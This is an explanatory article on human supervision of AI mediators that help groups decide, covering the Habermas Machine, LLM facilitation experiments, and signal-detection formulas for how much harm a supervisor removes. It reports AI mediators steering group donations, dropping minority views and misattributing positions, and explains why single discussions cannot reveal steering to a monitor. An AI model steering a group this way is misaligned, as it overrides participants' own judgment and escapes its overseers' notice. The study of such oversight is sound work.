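# Human Supervision of AI Systems That Mediate Group Decisions

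## What an AI mediator does and where a human can supervise it

An AI mediator is an AI system that helps the members of a group reach a joint decision. It may summarise their views, draft a text they could all accept, facilitate their discussion or propose a settlement to a dispute. Most AI mediators today run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text. The people making the decision are the participants. A common safety design adds a supervisor, a person who takes no part in the decision but can correct or stop the AI.

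Much of an AI mediator's appeal is its low cost. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 316 meeting facilitators in the United States, the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. An LLM costs very little by comparison and can serve many groups at once. However, a fault in its text can reach a whole group at once and may shift the group's decision for reasons that are not the participants' own (steering).

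### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team led from Google DeepMind presented in October 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The underlying language model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022 and is now outdated, but the procedure is still worth knowing in detail because every step is explicit and a human could supervise several of them.

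About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions average 65 words. A language model then uses the opinions to write 16 candidate group statements, each meant to express what the participants jointly accept.

A second, smaller model then predicts how each participant would rank the sixteen candidates. It takes one person's opinion and one candidate and returns a score, r, for how much that person would agree with it. The team trained it on earlier participants' rankings, split into pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that someone prefers statement a to statement b is exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), so equal scores give a probability of one half and a wide gap gives one close to 0 or 1. Sorting a person's scores from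 highest to lowest gives their predicted ballot.

The software then counts the ballots, which are predicted rather than cast by people. It uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Sometimes the results run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then traces chains of victories between candidates and rates each chain by its weakest victory. A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. The sixteen candidates are all attempts at one compromise, so some are bound to be near-duplicates, but these do not split the vote under this method.

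In the main experiments, the software ran this procedure several times, so participants received several winning statements. They rated and ranked these themselves, and their rankings determined which one was selected. Each participant then wrote a private critique of it, the software drafted revised statements using the critiques, and the participants ranked again. Finally, they chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The whole round took about 15 minutes per question.

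To compare the machine with people, the team trained one randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups to mediate and paid them a cash bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts, with no critiques. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more after the team corrected for length.

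The critiques helped, with between 64% and 68% of final choices going to the revised statement. Groups also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of participants on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, while groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not move. Participants in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

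The machine cannot check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if participants' opinions are ill-informed or harmful, the statement it produces may be too. Their precaution was to vet the questions before any discussion began.

Other AI mediators facilitate live conversations, draft messages for human mediators, or summarise mass consultations. Alsobay and colleagues had an LLM send each group a message every 90 seconds. In *LLMediator* (2023), the human mediator can use the AI's suggested message or change it. The models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, far more than a person could comfortably read, and represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest.

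### What it costs to block good output

When a supervisor holds back good output from the mediator, the group loses the benefit of it. A recent experiment gives some idea of how large that loss is. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. This was a hidden-profile task, a standard exercise in which the group as a whole has the information it needs but each member has only part of it. Everyone saw the same four attributes of each candidate, and each member saw two more that nobody else did.

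The researchers assigned 46 groups to each of three conditions: no facilitation, an LLM that messaged each member privately, and an LLM that messaged the whole group. The LLM had no access to the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly.

Without facilitation, 15 of the 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 26 (56.5%) in each LLM condition. A supervisor who blocked all of the LLM's messages would put groups back in the condition without facilitation, leading to roughly one fewer correct decision for every four groups.

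That figure is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28, which is compatible with a small effect or a very large one. A group also counted as correct only if all three members agreed, and the facilitated groups were more likely to be unanimous in general, so some of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. In Alsobay and colleagues' study of 281 groups, the LLM got more information into the discussion, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the groups' choices. Their task was harder, since every member's information pointed to the same wrong answer, and their LLM wrote on a fixed schedule. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains their different results.

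Slow approval can do as much damage as refusal. In the hiring experiment, one model scored possible interventions from 0 to 100, and a second model wrote a message only if a score was above 70. If the software found that anyone had written something new before it sent the message, it dropped the message and started again from the latest conversation. Each group sent about 26 messages, so even in a ten-minute discussion, twice the minimum length, a new one would arrive every 23 seconds on average. If a supervisor took half a minute to read and approve each of the mediator's messages, many would be out of date by the time they were approved.

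### Human oversight, defined

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it. A participant who happens to notice a bad sentence is not overseeing the system in this sense. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

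They name three ways for oversight to be effective, in rising order of difficulty. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For a mediator, this means the supervisor stops the AI and mediates in its place. The second is error detection, which requires the person to recognise inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the person and AI together do better than either would separately. It requires all of the above, and the supervisor must also leave sound output alone. Someone who stopped every message in the hiring experiment would catch every faulty one but fail badly at synergy, because they would also block the sound ones.

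Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people, often developers, look for patterns across many cases and then retrain the system or change the task around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts, including legal oversight duties such as the European Union's. One person can hold roles in several layers, and someone in the real-time layer can pass a problem to the systemic layer.

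All this is a framework rather than a finding, and it came out of a 2025 seminar that drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It was tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It was not tried out on mediation, but applying it there looks straightforward.

### Three places for a supervisor

A supervisor of the Habermas Machine could approve its text before release, watch it live, or review its records afterwards. None of the experiments by Tessler and colleagues had a supervisor, so the workload has to be calculated from their procedure.

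With approval before release, the AI's text reaches the group, or counts as final, only after a person approves it. Each question has two natural points for this, one before the initial statements go out and one before the revised ones. At the first point, the supervisor reads five opinions, about 325 words in total, and a statement of about 126 words. At 240 words a minute, this takes just under two minutes, plus half a minute for each additional statement. Judging whether a statement is fair to the opinions takes longer than reading it. At the second point, the supervisor also has to read the critiques. The AI writes in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, so careful approval uses up a good part of the time saved.

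The supervisor could approve the statement, ask for a new one, choose the runner-up from the simulated election, or edit the statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests editing, with a human facilitator using the AI to produce drafts and revising them before the group sees them. The predicted ballots were based on the original wording, so they don't cover the edited version. This is probably a small problem, because the supervisor could run the ranking model again on the edited text, and the participants still hold their real vote afterwards.

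Software can also do the approving. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a second AI agent approves or rejects each of the mediator's messages before the user sees it. Some grounds for rejection are mechanical, such as a second question mark or a fourth sentence. This check may well be useful, but it is not human oversight because no person is involved.

Human approval becomes harder as the group grows. A thousand opinions of average length come to 65,000 words, which would take a supervisor four and a half hours to read before judging the statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that it is already hard to tell whether a statement built from 1,000 opinions rests partly on opinions the model made up. One remedy they propose is to seat 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten, write a statement for each table, merge the tables' statements ten at a time, and then merge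 the ten results. Each of the 111 statements would rest on only ten texts, so a person could check any one of them. Checking all of them would be much more work, and the scheme still needs testing.

In live monitoring, the AI acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. Participants use the Habermas Machine privately, so a supervisor would have no conversation to watch and would see only the statements sent out and the ratings, rankings and critiques that come back. Four warm endorsements and one flat rejection, for example, would be a reason to look more closely. The supervisor could withdraw a statement, halt the round or take over during the few minutes in which participants rate the statement and write their critiques, but everyone would already have read it.

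People supervising a spoken discussion have more to watch and less time to react. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform whose software moderates video discussions, ideally among 8 to 15 people. More than 30,000 people took part between 2018 and 2025. A few administrators typically watch all the rooms of an event from one page, which shows how many people are in each room, where they are in the agenda, how long ago someone last spoke, and any warnings. Administrators can enter a room unseen and read its transcript. They can also message, mute or block a participant, or move the whole room to another stage of the agenda.

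After polling the other participants, the platform's software flags possibly abusive speech to the administrators. Gelauff and colleagues describe no equivalent flag for a badly judged prompt from the moderating software, so to catch one, a supervisor would have to be watching the room where it appeared. Their account shows that live monitoring is practical at scale, but it does not measure how much the administrators catch.

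A person can also review records after the discussions are over, usually from many groups. For the Habermas Machine, the records could include every opinion and critique, all sixteen candidate statements, the predicted and actual rankings, and each participant's position before and after. The reviewer can take days or weeks, but the review can't help a group that has finished unless the organisers treat its result as provisional. The reviewer can change the system by having developers retrain it, rewriting its instructions or withdrawing it from use. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this is systemic oversight, while approval and live monitoring are real-time oversight. A compliance officer might use any of the three.

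Some faults are visible only in records of many discussions, such as a tendency for groups to move towards whichever side the machine's statements favour. Tessler and colleagues tested for this and found no significant relationship. At a small scale, reviewers can read everything. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) reports a manual check of all the messages that LLMs wrote in a dispute-resolution experiment. The check found nothing harmful or invented, but the paper warns that this does not guarantee the same result in larger experiments or real disputes.

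### How little direct evidence there is

No published experiment appears to compare the results of groups that use an AI mediator with those of groups that use the same mediator under human supervision. There may be an exception in the research on AI-assisted human mediators and dashboards for facilitators, which is scattered across several fields.

None of the main studies tests a human supervising an AI mediator. Those that include a human mediator use one as an alternative to the AI. Tessler and colleagues compared their AI mediator with human mediators and with a simple exchange of opinions. Alsobay and colleagues compared no facilitator, a one-time written message, a human facilitator and an LLM facilitator. Córdova and colleagues did not include a human facilitator. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator,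 and reports that negative emotion fell significantly after the AI's messages but not after the human's.

Evidence on even that simpler comparison is limited. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) notes that earlier studies comparing LLM and human facilitators mostly looked at isolated messages, restricted turn-taking or particular kinds of dispute, and did not follow free discussion through to a decision.

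The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant known faults in some of a mediator's messages, randomly assign supervisors to half the groups, and count how many faults the supervisors stop and how many sound messages they block. For now, the closest substitutes are studies of people who check AI analyses of public consultations and much older research on people who operate other automated systems. Many of those tasks have a right answer to score the supervisor against, which a group statement usually lacks.

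## Which faults of an AI mediator a supervisor can see

Which faults a supervisor can catch depends on what information they have. They can spot an insult by reading only the AI's message. To see that the AI dropped someone's objection, they also have to read what the participants wrote. If the AI nudges groups towards one option, each discussion may look fine on its own, and the supervisor will see the fault only by comparing many groups.

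### Faults in the text itself

Supervisors can most easily catch faults that they can recognize from the text and some general knowledge. If a mediator calls one side of a dispute hysterical, the supervisor can delete the word without looking anything up. If a group statement on compulsory voting says that no democracy fines people for failing to vote, a supervisor who knows that Australia does will stop it. A supervisor who doesn't know can check, but has little reason to if the claim sounds reasonable. Comparing the statement with the participants' opinions may not help, because a participant may have made the false claim.

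A breach of confidence is harder to spot, because the supervisor has to know what was private. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a mediator for groups in which senior members have more power than junior ones. Members in the minority could send the mediator their views privately. It paraphrased these views, mixed in its own arguments to hide who had written what, and posted the result to the group.

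Suppose a junior member of such a group objects to a deadline because she will be in hospital that week. The mediator can pass on her objection without identifying her by saying that the deadline is too tight, but mentioning the hospital would reveal who she is. A supervisor could notice the mention of the hospital from the text alone, but would probably miss a pet phrase that her colleagues would recognise at once. In the experiment, the private channel increased minority members' participation but lowered their satisfaction and sense of safety, apparently in part because the majority discounted messages they thought came from a machine.

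### Faults that show only against the participants' own words

A transcript in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* includes an example of a misattributed position. Three people were dividing a donation between a rainforest charity, a children's charity and humanitarian aid for Sudan, while an LLM facilitator averaged their proposals. One of them, given the pseudonym Swan, had asked for 20% for the rainforest and 40% for each of the others. Near the end, Swan wrote "go 40-40-20" and, fifteen seconds later, "20 for rainforest".

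The facilitator entered this as 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan, so it announced a combined split of 21/34/45 when the correct one was about 14/34/52. Its message showed the full calculation, and the arithmetic was right, so only someone who checked the inputs against the chat would have found the error. The discussion ran out of time four seconds after the message.

An AI mediator can also add something that nobody said. In one session that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published with their 2024 paper, five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The Habermas Machine's winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to increase turnout, a compromise that none of the five had suggested. The revised statement changed only minor details. By the end, four of the five agreed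 that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

Adding a compromise that no participant proposed may not be a fault. Human mediators often do this, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that an AI could usefully propose plans that no participant has raised, as long as the participants can reject them. But a group statement is meant to express the participants' views, so a councillor who read this one would naturally assume that the idea came from them. A supervisor who had compared the statement with the five opinions could keep the compromise and label it as the AI's suggestion, which seems better than deleting it or leaving it unlabelled.

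Omissions are harder to notice than additions because they leave nothing in the text to question. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs, one of which was that tariffs are good for public discourse because they restart conversations about race and ethnicity. A summary without that opinion would still read well.

### How much AI summaries distort

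Nobody seems to have measured how often AI mediators drop or distort minority views in live group decisions. The closest evidence comes from AI summaries of opinion surveys and parliamentary debates.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a judge model trained on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion. On the tariff question, the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's, depending on which LLM wrote the summary. On a question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers assigned people to the minority at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so group size is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

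These score differences can't be converted into a share of minority views that were left out. The judge is also far from perfect, since its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, although the figure for the best general-purpose LLM was about 0.20.

The researchers also had software pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the one about tariffs and race. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. This set overlapped by less than 10% with the opinions of people who saw themselves as a minority. A supervisor who checked only the participants who said their view was unusual would therefore miss most of the unusual arguments.

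Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested whether a reader could work out from a summary what each speaker had argued. Five LLMs summarised 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and software scored the reconstruction against the original speech. Three experts checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

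The summaries from the two smallest models left out many of the people who spoke in the middle of a debate. The two Claude models favoured people who spoke early, and GPT-5 showed the least bias of this kind. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix the problem. Summarising each speech separately and then merging the results helped, which is encouraging for the virtual tables that Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose for large groups.

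Standard software scores are poor at comparing a summary with what people said. Cunningham and colleagues invented a short debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo wants pastries. They scored four summaries of it with BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. A faithful summary got 0.79. One that swapped John's and Paul's positions got 0.72, and one that left Ringo out got 0.71. A fair paraphrase got only 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately lowered the scores of the two bad summaries to about 0.50, but the fair paraphrase still got only 0.56. A supervisor who relied on a score like this would reject some good summaries and approve some bad ones.

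Researchers are working on better checks. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes mapping the reasons for and against each proposal in a debate and checking which ones the summary keeps. *When Models Disagree* (2026) argues that the usual evaluations cannot establish whether an LLM's account of public comments is faithful to them. It uses 1,260 comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock to argue for measuring where interpretations diverge. A supervisor could use either method to decide where to look first, but would still have to go back to the original words.

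Some distortions are invisible even to a supervisor who compares a summary with what people said. In one study of AI summaries of parliamentary debates, most of the models covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully than those by other parties. Every summary leaves things out, so a thin account of one conservative's speech does not show bias. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared many speeches and allowed for when each person had spoken.

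### The charity experiments

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by a team at Google DeepMind, gives some direct evidence of steering by AI mediators. It reports two experiments in which 879 participants worked in groups of three to divide $7,200 in real money among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, each with three different charities. Members privately proposed a split, discussed it by text chat for five minutes, and then privately proposed a final split. Groups whose members agreed more closely got more weight in the final donation, so everyone had a reason to seek consensus.

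In the first experiment (204 people), each group worked with three LLM facilitators in random order (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all given the same brief instructions. In the second (675 people), each group had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. Gemini mostly summarised in one of its rounds. In the other, it looked for particular problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and was supposed to speak only when it found one.

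Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. On a 100-point scale of agreement, groups in the second experiment gained 28.9 points on average without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. Facilitators had little room to improve consensus, since at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

The groups' allocations did change, at least for some charities. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. The average share in a three-way split is 33%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. In the first experiment, Gemini appeared to increase the share given to an animal welfare charity, but that experiment had no unfacilitated groups of its own, so the comparison is weaker.

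The steering analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had not chosen their sample size for it. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, with a p-value below 0.001, and would remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. But only about 75 groups in each condition discussed any given charity, and three people who have just agreed on a split are not three independent observations. If the test counted them separately, the p-value is too low. The effect is plausible but needs to be replicated.

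The researchers read the transcripts and found that facilitators often repeated the splits participants had proposed. This may be how it happens, because repetition could make an extreme proposal look like the natural starting point. In one discussion about two animal charities and one for orphans, the first participant suggested 40/40/20. Another had put down 50/50/0, with nothing for the orphans, but said they could easily change. The facilitator mentioned 50/50/0 in each of its last five messages, and the group adopted it.

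In the second experiment, participants preferred the rounds with an AI facilitator by a wide margin, and many explained that the AI had made sure everyone was heard. But the transcripts show that participants sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator (14 per discussion, against 15 without), and that these were no more evenly spread among the three members. When participants were asked after each round whether they had felt heard, their ratings were also no higher with a facilitator, averaging 4.4 out of 5 with either one and 4.5 without.

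The paper also reports that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the mediator steered them. This would be worrying if true, but the paper lists no survey question about trust, so the finding is less secure than the preference for facilitation. Either way, participants' satisfaction with a mediator is not evidence that it isn't steering them.

### Why one discussion cannot reveal steering

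A supervisor reading the discussion about the animal charities would see that the facilitator reported the proposals accurately and asked twice whether there was a case for giving something to the orphans. All three participants had favoured animals from the start, and afterwards they congratulated each other on the result. They might well have reached the same split on their own. The supervisor can't tell whether the AI changed the outcome, because this group never held the discussion without it.

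A supervisor can't tell much from a group's final allocation either. Suppose groups' allocations to a charity follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an assumption, not a figure from the paper). A shift of 5.5 points is then only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If a group was equally likely to have had a steering facilitator or none, a supervisor who saw only its allocation and used the best possible cut-off would guess correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

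Averages over many groups are less noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between groups with and without the mediator, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of groups needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 20 and δ = 5.5, this comes to about 210 groups in each arm, or 420 in total. The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread. If σ were 10, about 52 groups per arm would be enough, and if it were 30, it would take about 470. Detecting the summariser's smaller shift of 3.8 points, with σ back at 20, would take about 435.

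All of these groups have to discuss the same charity, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer already knows which charity to check. A reviewer who had to check all nine, and corrected for multiple comparisons, would need about 350 groups per arm. The best way to reduce that number is probably to record what each member wanted before the discussion, as this study did, and adjust for it. If groups' opening and final allocations correlated at 0.7, this would roughly halve the number of groups required.

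Many real uses of a mediator will never produce data like this. A council that puts one question to twenty groups has too few groups, and if all of them use the mediator, it has no comparison group. Reading the transcripts more carefully would not solve either problem. The practical solution is for developers or organisers to run randomised trials before deployment, comparing groups with and without the mediator on the kinds of questions it will handle. Comparing two versions of the mediator is cheaper, but it can't reveal a bias that both versions share.

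Tessler, Evans and colleagues see a similar risk in the Habermas Machine. The model that predicts participants' rankings will never be perfect, and they accept that its errors could subtly bias the statements, for instance if the people who supplied the training data were too alike. They conclude that AI in democratic processes will need ongoing monitoring, and human intervention when something goes wrong. To detect steering, the monitoring has to be statistical, and intervening will usually mean changing the system rather than correcting a message.

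### When agreement is the wrong target

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has a fault even when it works as intended, because it aims at agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overemphasises how desirable agreement is, keeps participation private, and reduces people to supplying opinions and rating texts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related argument by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not hold that deliberation should be structured towards consensus.

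Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes the point in a testable form. The experiments show that participants rank the machine's statements highly. This could be because they engaged with each other's views and reasoned their way to common ground, or because the machine found a wording that nobody minded. Flechtner argues that the published result can't distinguish between these explanations, not that it is wrong.

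A supervisor who approves statements one at a time has no obvious reason to object to one that nobody minds. For example, the session on compulsory voting could have produced a statement that voting matters and that the government should encourage it. The statement would contain nothing false or insulting, and everyone could probably sign it, but it would not say whether voting should be compulsory.

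Tessler, Evans and colleagues have a reply to much of this. By "common ground" they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be deep beliefs. A statement can therefore record both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on, giving the group an agenda for a later discussion or vote. They also stress that the AI's texts are only proposals, which participants can criticise, revise or reject, and that the AI's role is to support discussion, not to force opinions to converge.

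This is a good answer to the charge that such a machine must hide disagreement, but a less convincing defence of the version Tessler, Evans and colleagues tested, which chose statements by predicted endorsement. That version would keep a sentence recording a disagreement only if it predicted that participants would like it. The right to reject a statement doesn't help much either, since the worry is about statements that people are happy to accept. The researchers concede that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements, although those from small groups were informative.

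A supervisor can catch part of this fault if the rules require a statement to answer the question and name any remaining disagreement. Someone who has read the opinions can then check whether the statement does both, but not whether the participants reasoned together.

For that, Flechtner recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a deliberation, each participant rates a list of considerations (values and arguments that bear on the issue) and ranks some policies. For every pair of participants, the index compares how similar they are on the considerations with how similar they are on the policies:

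DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ(considerations) − ρ(policies)|

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the two people's answers, and the average is over all pairs. A pair whose answers have a correlation of 0.8 on considerations and 0.7 on policies scores 0.8. Two opponents with correlations of −0.6 and −0.5 also score 0.8, because they disagree about policies nearly as much as they disagree about considerations. A pair with 0.7 on considerations and only 0.1 on policies scores −0.2. The index is therefore higher when people share an understanding of the issue, whether or not they end up agreeing.

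Across twelve citizens' assemblies, deliberation raised the index by about 0.10 on average. Flechtner also reports 1,320 simulated discussions among AI models, in which the index rose by only about 0.03 even when the models had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. This is a reason not to let AI models deliberate in people's place, but it is little evidence about people who use an AI mediator. A more relevant test would measure the index in human groups before and after they use the Habermas Machine, and compare the change with that in groups who talk to each other directly.

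## How to calculate the harm a supervisor removes

A supervisor will sometimes miss a fault even when it is visible, and will sometimes stop a draft that was fine. The harm they remove overall depends on how often they make each mistake and how common faults are. Because measurements on AI mediators are lacking, the main example below uses invented numbers, and the evidence comes from medicine, visual search and experiments on people working with AI.

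### Seeing better and being more suspicious

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. The theory starts from two proportions. The hit rate, h, is the share of faulty outputs the supervisor flags. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound outputs the supervisor flags.

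Imagine that each draft gives the supervisor some impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions from sound drafts form a bell curve, and those from faulty drafts form a second bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap, because some sound drafts look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The supervisor draws a line somewhere and flags every draft beyond it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

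d' = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.645. A supervisor with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d' of 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17. Someone who flagged drafts at random would have equal hit and false alarm rates and a d' of zero.

The position of the line is the criterion:

c = −(z(h) + z(f)) / 2

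The value of c is zero if the line is halfway between the peaks, positive if the supervisor wants more evidence before flagging a draft, and negative if they flag readily. The supervisor above has a c of 0.56, so they are fairly cautious about intervening.

A supervisor's hit rate can therefore rise without the supervisor getting better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. Suppose this supervisor's hit rate rises from 70% to 90%. If the false alarm rate is still 5%, d' has risen from 2.17 to 2.93, and the supervisor has become better at telling the drafts apart. If d' is still 2.17, the false alarm rate must have risen to about 19%, and the supervisor has only become more suspicious. Better information or training can improve the supervisor's ability to tell drafts apart, but an instruction to be more careful may well only make the supervisor more suspicious.

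*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the second kind of change can be in AI overseers. Five LLMs checked restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks the recommending AI had supposedly made. With these accounts, the overseers' hit rate stayed at 99% to 100%, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Their d' hardly changed (2.42 without an account, 2.66 with a detailed one), so nearly all of the fall in accuracy, from 80% to 70%, came from the overseers being readier to report errors. The study included no human overseers, who might react differently.

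Sensitivity also depends on the fault. A group statement that contains an insult is easy to distinguish from a sound one, so d' is high. For steering, d' can be close to zero. In the earlier charity example, a supervisor who sees only one group's allocation has a d' of about 0.28. To catch 70% of the steered groups, that supervisor would also have to flag about 60% of the unsteered groups.

All of this assumes that someone can say which outputs are faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker think the theory also works for unfair outputs, but only once the organisation has chosen a standard of fairness. Likewise, if one supervisor of an AI mediator thinks a compromise nobody proposed is a fault and another thinks it is good mediation, they need to settle that before anyone can calculate a hit rate.

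### From hit rate to harm removed

Suppose a mediator writes N drafts and a share p of them, the fault rate, are faulty. Count the harm from each faulty draft as one unit, so the total without a supervisor is N·p. The supervisor flags a share h of the faulty drafts and successfully corrects a share s of those, which removes N·p·h·s units. They also flag a share f of the N·(1 − p) sound drafts. If a share q of these needless interventions do one unit of harm each, that adds N·(1 − p)·f·q. Dividing the difference by N·p gives the net share of harm removed:

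h·s − ((1 − p)/p)·f·q

The calculation includes s because noticing a fault does not fix it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs enough causal power over the system or its effects to make a difference. A supervisor has limited power when withdrawing a statement that everyone has already read, or when the only option is to request a new draft that may repeat the fault. The calculation includes q because human oversight can introduce errors of its own, as Gaube and colleagues point out. A supervisor might cut a sentence that seemed repetitive but was the only mention of one participant's objection.

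If p = 2%, h = 70%, f = 5%, s = 80% and q = 10%, then 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. On average, the supervisor flags 14 of these and corrects 11.2. The supervisor also flags 49 of the 980 sound drafts and does harm in 4.9 cases. The net gain is 6.3 units out of 20, so the supervisor removes 31.5% of the harm, well below the 70% hit rate.

The false alarms matter so much because sound drafts outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. If 10% of drafts were faulty, the same supervisor would remove about 51% of the harm, and if 1% were, only 6.5%. The break-even point is

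p = f·q / (h·s + f·q)

which is about 0.9% here. Below that fault rate, the supervisor adds more harm than they remove. This means that improving the mediator can turn a useful supervisor into a harmful one, unless the supervisor also changes how they work.

They can do this by asking for more evidence before they intervene. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a study of people who work with automated classifiers, explains that the criterion that gives the best results depends on the payoffs. In this model, the best criterion is

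c = ln( ((1 − p)/p) × (q/s) ) / d'

so it rises as faults become rarer. The table compares the supervisor above with three others who check the same 1,000 drafts, with s and q unchanged.

| Supervisor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Faulty drafts flagged (of 20) | Sound drafts flagged (of 980) | Net harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 14 | 49 | 31.5% |
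| More suspicious | 90% | 18.7% | 2.17 | 18 | 184 | −19.8% |
| Best criterion | 60% | 2.7% | 2.17 | 12 | 27 | 34.4% |
| Sees better | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 18 | 49 | 47.5% |

The more suspicious supervisor catches four more faults than the original one but leaves the groups worse off than they would be with no supervisor. Using the best criterion gives only a small improvement at this fault rate, but it matters much more when faults are rarer. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the original supervisor would increase the harm by 43%, while one with the same d' and the best criterion would reduce it by about 17%.

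The formula leaves out the supervisor's time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when checking AI work is worth the time it takes. His break-even error rate is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost to an error that gets through and the time needed to repair one. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and dealing with one that gets through takes 600, checking is not worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. These inputs are also illustrative, and the closeness to 0.9% is a coincidence.

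### When some faults are much worse than others

Counting all harms as equal is convenient but unrealistic. A clumsy sentence in a group statement might irritate someone for a minute, while a breach of confidence could cost a participant their job. If the average fault does r times as much harm as a needless intervention that goes wrong, the net share becomes

h·s − ((1 − p)/p)·f·q / r

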